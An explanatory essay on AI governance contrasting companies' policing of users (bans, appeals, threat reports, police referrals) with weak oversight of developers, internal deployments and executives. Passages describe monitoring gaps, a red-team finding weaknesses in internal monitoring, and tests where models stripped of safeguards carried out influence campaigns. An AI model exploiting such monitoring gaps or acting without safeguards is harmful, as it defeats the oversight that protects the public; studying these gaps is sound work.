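# Oversight of AI Users and Oversight of AI Developers

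## What the two kinds of oversight are

User oversight means an AI company monitoring its customers and enforcing its rules against them. Developer oversight means checks on the company itself by someone who can find problems and have them corrected. It covers the company's decisions, its internal use of its models and the power those models give it. Both terms apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude).

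User oversight is now routine. Frontier developers publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with the models, and employ teams to catch violations and close accounts. Developers themselves receive less oversight. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies' own use of their most capable models as facing "limited external oversight", and much of the paper lists the information outsiders would need from the companies.

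The gap matters more because a few companies hold the strongest models, and their choices affect people who have never dealt with them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) make this point about research, where a company that uses its best model to design the next one privately decides which products everyone else will get and how soon.

### The four parts of oversight

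An overseer needs information about what the other party did, a rule that the conduct can break, and the power to stop or penalise that conduct. The overseer must also be independent, so the party under scrutiny must not be able to pay, overrule or dismiss them. A restaurant inspector has all four: a right to enter the kitchen, a hygiene code, the power to close the restaurant, and a salary that the restaurant does not pay.

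Overseers often have independence or access to information, but not both. In 2026 the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter listing questions about the company's security incidents that, in Casar's view, it had not fully answered. Casar asked which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the three incidents under discussion were the only ones. As a member of Congress, he was independent of Anthropic, but on these points he knew only what the company had chosen to tell him.

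### A customer's request

Suppose a customer asks a model to plan a covert election campaign, with fake accounts posing as voters, false stories about a candidate and a hidden sponsor. The company running the model can see the request because it passes through the company's systems. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers that flag likely violations and a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse.

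The rules for users are fairly clear. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits them from creating fake personas to mislead people about how widely a view is held, concealing who sponsors a political message, or spreading false information about candidates. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, goes further and bans any mass production of messages for or against a candidate, even if the messages aren't deceptive. If a user breaks the rules, the model may refuse the request, and Anthropic reserves the right to warn the customer or to slow, limit, suspend or end their use. The company is also reasonably independent of the customers it oversees, since they pay it but it can usually afford to lose one account.

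OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user, whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who is now prime minister. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents, fake social media accounts to stir up anger over the cost of living, and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, attached to memes that almost nobody had viewed. The most popular one they found on Pixiv had 108 views.

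OpenAI banned the account and published the case in February 2026. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported the case the same day, with comments OpenAI's lead investigator made to reporters. The public therefore learned of the request about four months after it was made, and through OpenAI's own version of events.

The case also shows the limits of user oversight. A refusal blocks only one tool, and this user's colleagues seem to have managed with others, including Chinese models run on their own machines. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how many similar requests the company had missed.

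### Internal deployment

An executive making the same request might be using an internally deployed model, meaning one used inside the company that built it. Researchers define the boundary of internal deployment in two ways.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits internal deployment to systems that a company makes available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use much the same definition. Under this definition, internal deployment is often a stage before public release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public did. Stix and colleagues expect this stage to lengthen, and think some future systems may only ever be used inside the company, because a leading firm has reasons to keep its best model away from competitors.

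Charnock and colleagues deliberately depart from this. They consider a model internally deployed when the company uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the company's own AI research, development or infrastructure. Examples include writing training code, generating training data, running safety evaluations and maintaining the systems on which the models run. The definition applies whether or not customers can buy the same model, because how much freedom a company gives its models and what would catch a mistake matter in both cases. They use a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that nobody outside the company can use. These pose an additional problem because outsiders can hardly judge how capable they are or how much harm would follow if someone stole them.

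The two definitions classify some cases differently. If a version of Claude writes Anthropic's production code while customers pay to use the same version, it is internally deployed under Charnock and colleagues' definition but not under Stix and colleagues'. Helping with an executive's election campaign is not a privileged task, although an unreleased model that the executive could use would very likely be doing privileged work elsewhere in the company. For questions of oversight, it is safer to use the broad definition, which covers any model at work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

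Internal versions of a model may refuse fewer requests than public ones. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters because anyone might use them. Kwon and Casper explain that internal users are known employees in an environment the company controls, so the company can accept weaker safeguards in return for better performance. For research, developers often use "helpful-only" models, which are designed to comply with any request. These have a legitimate use, since researchers can't measure what a model would do in the wrong hands if it refuses to try. Stix and colleagues add a less reassuring explanation, which is that safeguards often reduce capability, and a company that wants to look safe to customers has less reason to invest in safeguards for a model those customers never see.

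Anthropic has measured how much the version matters for requests of this kind. In tests it reported in April 2026, models had to plan and carry out an influence campaign of several steps without human prompting. The company's latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, but without the safeguards, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half. Anthropic added that these models would still need a good deal of human direction, though that judgement applied only to the models it had in April. By August, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) was reporting on an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Anthropic's later Mythos 5, which the company had no plans to release and had not put through its full set of pre-release tests.

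Internal versions may also have more access to the company's systems. A customer's chatbot cannot change the company's production systems, but an internal model may be able to read and alter the company's code and start training runs. Some employees may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Kwon and Casper note that an employee with the right permissions could use the system prompt to turn a system towards harmful ends.

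A company also chooses who can use the model at all. Stix and colleagues describe a range from the whole company, through selected teams, to the board and top executives, and at the narrowest, the chief executive alone. They acknowledge that much of their account is inferred, because companies publish so little about their internal practice.

### An executive's request

If an executive of a frontier developer asked an unreleased model for the same covert campaign, that would be insider misuse, which is harmful or illegitimate use of a model by the developer's own staff or leaders.

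Whether anyone sees the request depends on what the company logs and who reads the logs. In 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, concluded from public materials that companies' internal use of AI was largely unmonitored. That is no longer true of every company. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, and in August 2026 Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, wrote that it had extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Anthropic's monitoring is "offline", meaning it does not intervene as the work happens, and the company was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This is real progress, but those controls are not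 aimed at an executive who runs such agents on purpose, or who only talks a plan through with the model.

It is also harder to identify the rule that applies to a developer's own staff. Anthropic applies its usage policy to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products or services, which could be read to include its staff. But the examples that follow mention only app users, businesses, cloud customers and the end users of other firms' products, and an unreleased model may not count as a product. Companies may well have internal rules that settle the matter, but outsiders mostly cannot tell. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose which internal uses they prohibit, what policies bind their staff, and roughly how many people have access, at what level of seniority. Election law applies to executives as it does to everyone else, but a prosecutor needs some evidence to act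 on.

The model itself might not stop an executive who has a version without the usual refusals. The remaining checks are colleagues, who may work for the executive, and the board, which would have to find out first. Stix and colleagues expect "little to no meaningful oversight" where only the leadership has access.

Probably nobody outside the company would learn of it. Kwon and Casper list the ways trouble with a public model comes to light, including user reports, independent research, press coverage and the attention of competitors. Internal use triggers none of these. The campaign's posts might still surface, as the memes about Takaichi did. But OpenAI's investigators could tie those memes to a plan because they had the planner's prompts, and here the prompts would be on the servers of the executive's own company. That leaves detection to an employee willing to speak out, an outside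 assessor the company has let in, or a regulator. The regulator's legal authority is uncertain in some places. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI law covers internal deployment at all.

### Borderline cases

A company that monitors its own staff is doing developer oversight without independence. This works about as well as user oversight when the staff being monitored are junior. If a security team catches a junior engineer misusing a model, it has the logs and a rule to enforce, it can have the engineer dismissed, and the engineer has no power over the team. The oversight gets weaker as the staff being monitored become more senior, and the most senior people set the security team's budget.

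Contractors fit neither category neatly. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers converse with its models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged messages. Anthropic later had one of its models screen the transcripts, and staff read a selection of those it flagged. They found no clearly concerning misuse. User oversight covers what the contractors typed, while developer oversight covers the fact that the filters were off for eleven months, a fault that Anthropic itself found and published. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's own governance, can demand an outside audit of such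 reports but had not done so when the story appeared.

Anthropic's policy allows it to sign contracts with government bodies that adapt its restrictions to their mission and legal powers, if "in Anthropic's judgment" the remaining safeguards are adequate. User oversight covers whether an agency keeps to its contract, but not whether Anthropic should have granted the exception. The developer makes that decision, and the policy doesn't provide for anyone else to review it.

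Outside assessment is the examination of a company's models or practices by a body the company does not control. The assessor can provide information and some independence even if it has no power to penalise the company. Charnock and colleagues describe how a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR could report the weaknesses, but fixing them was up to Anthropic.

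## How AI companies police their users

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company writes the rules, looks for violations, chooses the penalty and hears the appeals. OpenAI appears to work in much the same way, based on what it has published.

### Rules, detection and bans

Anthropic enforces its usage policy, its terms of service and a regional policy, which lists the countries where people may use its products. It can change these rules at any time. In October 2026 it revised the usage policy for the first time in over a year. TechSpot's *Being mean to AI could get you banned* reported that the new version prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel" treatment of Claude.

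Detection starts with automated classifiers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes them as Claude models prompted or trained to spot particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. For child sexual abuse images, Anthropic also uses hash matching, which turns each uploaded picture into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. Hash matching only finds pictures that someone has already identified, so the company also has a classifier for new ones. In the first half of 2026, hash matching led to 12,614 reports and the classifier to 2,018.

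Staff then review at least some of what the software flags. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described one such case in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers decided whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. Anthropic's bans in early 2026 averaged about 63,000 a day, so most reviews must be much quicker than the investigations that companies publish.

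The mildest penalty is a warning. For businesses that connect their software to Claude, Anthropic bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, so a business can get one because of what its customers typed. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of the usage policy, for breaches of its terms and for signing up from an unsupported country. It can also put a whole organisation on hold over unusual activity, which locks out even members who have done nothing wrong. Banned users can still delete their accounts and export their data, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, depending on the violation.

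### Appeals and the ban figures

To appeal a ban, a user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews the appeal. The same team designs the detection systems, so it is checking its own work.

Anthropic (2025) counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024. The number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and then rose to 1.45 million (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it was almost eight times higher than that.

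| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | about 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% |

Between the last two periods, appeals grew about as fast as bans, but the number of overturned bans grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, become more generous on appeal, or banned a different mix of users, and the totals are consistent with all three explanations.

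Only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed, so the 11% also can't be treated as the error rate for all bans. If the rest had been wrongly banned at the same rate, Anthropic would have shut about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. That estimate is probably far too high, since someone running hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. The 42,000 overturned bans, about 0.4% of the total, probably undercount the mistakes, because some people with a good case will have given up or lost.

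In October 2026, as complaints about bans spread among developers, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 argued in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) that appeals were close to useless. It reasoned that people who take the trouble to appeal are mostly heavy users who depend on Claude for their work. This may be true, but the outlet had no data on who appeals.

The ban figures are an even weaker measure of how much misuse there is. They include breaches of the terms of service and of regional limits, so a student who opened a harmless account from an unsupported country counts the same as someone planning a cyberattack. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason. Its 2025 updates mentioned only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban, and in January 2026 it added the terms and the regional policy, so some of the later increase may come from enforcing different rules. The user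 base also changed during that time, and one person can open many accounts. Without the number of active users, nobody outside the company can work out what share of them it bans.

Anthropic's child safety figures are hard to compare over time for similar reasons. The company reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024 and made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, but in between it added the classifier for new images and started counting reports instead of pieces of content. Companies still publish more about child safety than about any other kind of misuse. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations, found that companies report child abuse material but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

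Bans also can't stop people from using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, wrote that misuse incidents had "grown precipitously" and that many involved such models. They estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A determined user whom Anthropic or OpenAI bans can therefore switch to a model that is only slightly worse.

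### Reports to the authorities

Companies send reports of child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes them to the police. For threats of violence, companies decide for themselves when to call the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 could be too few or too many. The company has promised more regular figures, and *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

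The hardest case so far is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. An 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for telling the police, so the company told nobody. The killer had also opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company found it only after the killer's name became public.

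OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider referring them to the police, and O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria it would report the account it banned in June 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, as DW reported. But with a lower threshold, the police will also hear about more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

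The case has raised questions about OpenAI's management as well as about the user. Lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) allege that staff recommended telling the police and that the company's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, user oversight worked until an executive had to make a decision. OpenAI disclosed after the shooting that it had not told the police, but O'Leary's letter did not mention any disagreement among staff. British Columbia sued the company in September, and according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), no court has ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company.

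### Identity checks and limits on access

A banned user can often come back with a new email address, so companies increasingly want to know who their users are. Anthropic introduced identity checks in 2026. According to its help page, preserved in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce the usage policy and comply with the law, and users might have to complete them to reach "certain capabilities". Users upload a photo of an identity document and scan their face through a service called Persona.

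Under rules that took effect on November 12, 2026, Anthropic also bars people and businesses in unsupported regions from using Claude, along with companies elsewhere controlled by owners in those regions. China is one of those regions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* explained.

OpenAI applies different limits by age. Constantin and Rijo both described its plan to withhold practical weapons information from under-18s, even those who show no sign of violent intent.

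Governments sometimes decide who can use the strongest models. In June 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and barred everyone outside the US from using them. Anthropic then halted access, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026).

### Threat reports

Companies publish a small number of their investigations as threat reports. OpenAI has done so since early 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says the reports are meant to help the industry and wider society recognise and avoid such threats. Anthropic lists three of its own from 2025, including one on what it called the first reported case of cyber espionage orchestrated by AI.

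Many of the cases have obvious victims outside the company. In February 2026 OpenAI described a fake dating agency, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. Adverts led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then took over on Telegram and pressed them for increasingly large payments, the last of which the scammers called the "kill". Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to other scammers. In August OpenAI banned the accounts of scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked them from registering new ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

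Much of the evidence in these reports comes from the offenders. OpenAI relied on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT when it judged that the dating scam might be making thousands of dollars a day, and it acknowledged that it couldn't verify this. The fake lawyers are easier to confirm because the FBI issued a public warning, as did at least one real law firm they had impersonated.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes campaigns that concerned the company's own business, run by two groups of accounts that it had banned and believed to be Chinese. The first group probably belonged to a private technology company working for provincial governments in China. Its staff posed as Americans on social media and blamed data centres for rising household electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories about power prices.

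The second group produced cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked this group to a set of accounts on X whose owners falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. The evidence for this link is thinner, because none of the accounts making the claim seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The investigators relied instead on public behaviour, such as accounts from both sets quoting the same post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI therefore described itself only as a likely target.

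Hardly anyone engaged with either campaign. OpenAI found no evidence that the first had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts, and it gave the second the lowest rating on its scale for how far influence operations spread. It argued that both were worth publicizing because they revealed what Chinese operators intended and which messages they were testing.

Readers may reasonably be a little suspicious of OpenAI's decision to give two failed campaigns a report of their own, because the subject suited the company. OpenAI depends on data centres, and electricity prices are a common reason for opposing them. A reader could conclude that people who complain about their bills are repeating Chinese propaganda, although OpenAI did write that the debate was legitimate and that the operators were exploiting concerns people already had.

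Other cases make self-interest a less convincing explanation for the reports as a whole. OpenAI has reported several failed campaigns unrelated to its business, including the one against Sanae Takaichi. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a self-described expert community in Israel that Russian operators had promoted with ChatGPT, again to small audiences. A more embarrassing report in October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers Russian and Iranian campaigns that used ChatGPT along with fake journalists and a fake think tank. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026) reports that the operators planted propaganda in media outlets around the world and that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. OpenAI had never before reported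 a campaign it considered high-impact.

A bigger problem is that outsiders see only the cases a company chooses to publish. The state-linked campaigns in these reports came from China, Russia and Iran. Most such campaigns may come from those countries, but the published cases would look the same if OpenAI had also caught a major customer or a friendly government doing this and kept quiet.

### Gains to the company and legal duties

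AI companies have good commercial reasons to police their users. Removing scammers reduces fraud, and catching dangerous users early lowers the risk of lawsuits and of the kind of publicity that followed Tumbler Ridge. Enforcement also protects the product. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on a "model-distillation campaign". Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Such a campaign mainly harms OpenAI, because it can give a competitor much of the benefit of OpenAI's research without the cost.

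Policing users is useful to the people it protects, and AI companies would do a fair amount of it without being forced to. They are much less willing to pay someone to examine their own conduct.

The law already requires some of this policing. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires Anthropic to publish reports on its content moderation, enforcement and complaint handling. The report for May to December 2025 covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act, and Anthropic noted that the official format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

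Anthropic also has to answer lawful requests for user data. It publishes the number of US national security demands it receives only as a range, with a year's delay. For 2024, the range was 0 to 99.

Companies go further than the law requires. They publish threat reports voluntarily, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool, guidance for other developers, and support for police investigators.

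### The power to ban

Losing an account can be serious for someone who relies on a model for work, and the decision is almost entirely the company's. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* collected complaints from people who had lost their accounts right after verifying their identity with a Russian passport. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. He used it for work, and said Anthropic charged him for his subscription and blocked him two days later without an explanation.

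In a letter to a user in Georgia, Anthropic's security team wrote that its automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of usage policy violations and that staff had confirmed the finding. The team didn't name any violation. Another user appealed unsuccessfully.

These reports come from the users themselves, and some of the bans may have been correct. Anthropic had also been blocking people who used VPNs to reach Claude from unsupported countries, and a Russian passport might have added to other evidence that a user was in Russia. Some people with Chinese passports passed the same check. But Anthropic's published policy did not mention nationality when Meduza wrote about it, and the November rules, as EconoTimes described them, concern residence and ownership. A Russian living in New Zealand should qualify under both. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie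 Scans* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not responded publicly to the specific complaints but had said it used verification for security and compliance.

If Anthropic told every banned user exactly what had given them away, scammers would learn how to avoid detection. The vague notices it sends instead also make it very hard for an innocent user to prove a mistake. An outside reviewer who could see the evidence in confidence would solve much of this problem, but Anthropic's own staff handle appeals. A banned customer could try suing, but few people will go to court over a monthly subscription, and the user in Georgia would first have had to find out what he was accused of.

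## The view that companies will not pay to be checked

One explanation for the gap between user oversight and developer oversight is that AI companies gain from policing their customers and lose from letting anyone police them. As with pollution, preventing harm mostly benefits people outside the company, so the company spends too little on it. Developer oversight is even harder to fund because it would restrain the people who would decide whether to pay for it.

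### Public goods

A public good, such as a flood barrier, benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. Preventing an AI disaster is a public good too. If one company pays for the work, people who have never used its products are safer, and its competitors avoid the backlash.

The economist Mancur Olson explained why groups tend to supply too little of such goods. His encyclopedia entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008), which sums up a theory he first published in 1965, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff. Each farmer gets the higher prices whether or not he pays dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, and his own dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. A farmer who cares only about his income therefore does not pay.

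Small groups are better at providing goods that benefit all their members. Olson imagined an industry with two large firms that gain equally from any lobbying. Each firm gets half the benefit of what it spends, which may be enough to make the spending worthwhile. Each also notices what the other does, so they can bargain over who pays. If one member of a group has much more at stake than the others, it may pay for the good by itself, and the rest then have no reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

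Suppose a measure is worth 100 to the whole group and costs 10. A member that gets more than a tenth of the benefit gains even if it pays the full cost alone. But it will usually buy less than would be best for the group, because it ignores the benefit to everyone else.

This fits user oversight fairly well. A few large companies build frontier AI, and each bears enough of the damage from misuse of its own product to make policing its users worthwhile, even if competitors benefit too.

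But much of the harm from AI would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people other than those making the decisions. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared AI's potential harms with those of pollution and tobacco, and said that companies may systematically spend too little on preventing harm that arrives long after their decisions. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers "only internalise some of the potential cost" of the risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety research also has high upfront costs, and that its benefits spill over to other companies. These arguments are mostly inferred from economic theory, and the 2025 safety report acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

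### The guardian's guard

Externalities can't fully explain why companies treat the two kinds of oversight so differently, because a covert propaganda campaign harms outsiders whether a customer or an executive runs it. The conflict of interest does differ, since an executive who pays for developer oversight is paying someone to limit what executives can do.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), addresses a general form of this problem. Its title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put a wife under guard because the guards could not be trusted either. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Plato had been more optimistic, and one of his characters found it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

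Hurwicz considered enforcement successful when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. A company can often deter its customers from breaking the rules because it can close their accounts. Its leaders are harder to deter if they choose the overseer, set the budget and decide what happens to the findings, because they can then make the penalty for their own misconduct as small as they like.

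One of Hurwicz's examples shows how a chain of supervisors can fail. Officials in an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to theirs, so each layer of oversight shared in the wrongdoing. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation. Hurwicz thought they probably acted out of self-interest, since the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

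He saw several other ways to stop the endless chain. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", are honest and have enough power or respect to discourage misconduct by others. Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise their subordinates. Three guards can watch each other in a circle, while the first also watches the treasure. None of these arrangements lets a guard hire and dismiss his own overseer, which is what a company does when it buys oversight of its leaders on its own terms.

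Company leaders with good intentions may sincerely believe that outsiders would misunderstand the technology, leak secrets or slow down useful work. Kwon and Casper accept that the companies have legitimate trade secrets to protect. But leaders who judge for themselves how much outside scrutiny is reasonable are likely to settle on too little.

### A rule for when companies pay

The argument fits into a simple rule. A company funds a check if

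sB > C + D

B is the harm that the check would prevent, and s is the share of that harm the company would bear. C is the monetary cost of the check. D is how much the company's leaders value the freedom they would give up. B, C and D are in the same unit, say millions of dollars.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a check would prevent harm worth 100, the company would bear a fifth of that harm, and the check costs 10. Watching customers takes no freedom from the company's leaders, so D is 0. Letting someone watch the leaders takes away freedom they value at 30, so D is 30.

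| Invented case | What the company saves (sB) | What it gives up (C + D) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User oversight | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Developer oversight | 20 | 40 | No |
| Developer oversight, with a subsidy covering C | 20 | 30 | No |
| User oversight in a more concentrated industry | 35 | 10 | Yes |
| Developer oversight in a more concentrated industry | 35 | 70 | No |

Both checks are well worth having for society as a whole. Each prevents harm of 100, and developer oversight costs only 40 even if the leaders' lost freedom is included.

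In this example, the externality and the conflict of interest block developer oversight only in combination. The company would accept the check despite the conflict of interest if it bore all the harm, because it would then save 100. It would also pay for the check if its leaders gave up nothing, even with four-fifths of the harm falling on others. A government could therefore help either by making the company bear more than 40% of the harm or by finding a form of oversight that restricts the leaders less.

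Paying for the check is less effective. If a subsidy covers the full cost of 10, the leaders still lose 30 to save 20. The company would agree only if the subsidy exceeded 20, twice the cost of the check, and anything above that cost would in effect be a payment to the leaders for submitting to the check. For the same reason, a government that offers AI companies free inspections might find that few accept.

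An obvious weakness of the rule is that nobody can observe D directly. One can always explain a refused check by saying that D must have been large, and an accepted one by saying that it must have been small. The argument therefore needs independent evidence of what leaders stand to lose. A clear counterexample would be a company that, without outside pressure, paid for a check that it could not control and that could stop its leaders.

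### Greater concentration

Olson's theory gives some reason to welcome a more concentrated industry. If there are fewer AI companies, each bears a larger share of the damage from a disaster that discredits the whole industry. In the last two rows of the table, this share is 35%. The company then gains 25 from user oversight instead of 10, so it has reason to buy more.

The leaders' freedom also becomes more valuable as the company gains power. Stix and colleagues describe how AI that automates AI research could create a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading company is best placed to extend its lead. They worry that such a company could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. Its leaders would have far more to lose from an inspection than the leaders of one company among twenty. In the table, the value of their freedom doubles to 60, which more than offsets the company's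 larger share of the harm.

This result depends on the invented numbers, which leave the harm prevented at 100. A more powerful company could also do more damage. If the harm rose to 300 and the company still bore 35% of it, developer oversight would save the company 105 and cost 70, so the company would pay for it. In practice, though, the company's share is likely to fall as the harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A disaster that cost society ten times the company's value would cost the company no more than one that just bankrupted it.

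Olson also expected small groups to bargain, and AI companies could agree to restrain one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. When the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible.

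If the risk is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint can each be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. If the risk is high enough, restraint is stable and unrestricted racing is not. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies care only about their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about losses to society.

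Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, which makes restraint harder. The longer a company can hide them, the larger the lead it can build before its competitor responds, and the more tempting it becomes to cheat. Each company therefore has a reason to want its competitor inspected, and might agree to be inspected in return. Such mutual inspection would resemble Hurwicz's circle of guards.

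AI company leaders have shown some sign of interest in such a bargain. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But supporting the idea in public is much easier than letting a competitor's inspectors in.

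An agreement between companies would also cover only what they want to know about each other. That would include how capable each other's models were and how fast they were improving, but it might leave out how executives used those models in politics. Olson's own example of two cooperating firms involved lobbying for subsidies and tax loopholes, and a group small enough to cooperate on safety could also cooperate against regulation.

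### Competition and security

Security for unreleased models is a hard test of a company's incentives, because the company would be a major victim if they were stolen. s should be fairly high under the rule above.

Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect companies to protect these models too weakly. They say that to secure a highly capable internal model, a company would have to develop it on computers cut off from the internet, limit who can use it, install hardware that prevents anyone from copying it out, check suppliers for tampering, and monitor its own staff for insider threats. These measures are expensive at the start and slow the company's use of the model.

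The delay may matter more to a company than the financial cost. A company that is first to automate much of its research can use the results to improve its next model, so a lead of a few months may grow. Leaders who believe this will accept a higher risk of theft to avoid falling behind. The 2025 safety report describes a similar effect across whole markets. Economic theory suggests that markets reward risk-taking when being first brings large advantages, and risk-taking may then become common among surviving companies.

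Kwon and Casper argue from incentives and do not measure what companies spend on security, so their argument can't show how large the shortfall is. It does show that a company might underspend on protecting itself, even before anyone asks it to protect other people from its leaders. A company far ahead of its competitors could better tolerate the delay, but its leaders would also lose the most freedom if they were checked.

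### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers better data on what companies do when they design their own oversight. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies also suffered when others failed through carelessness.

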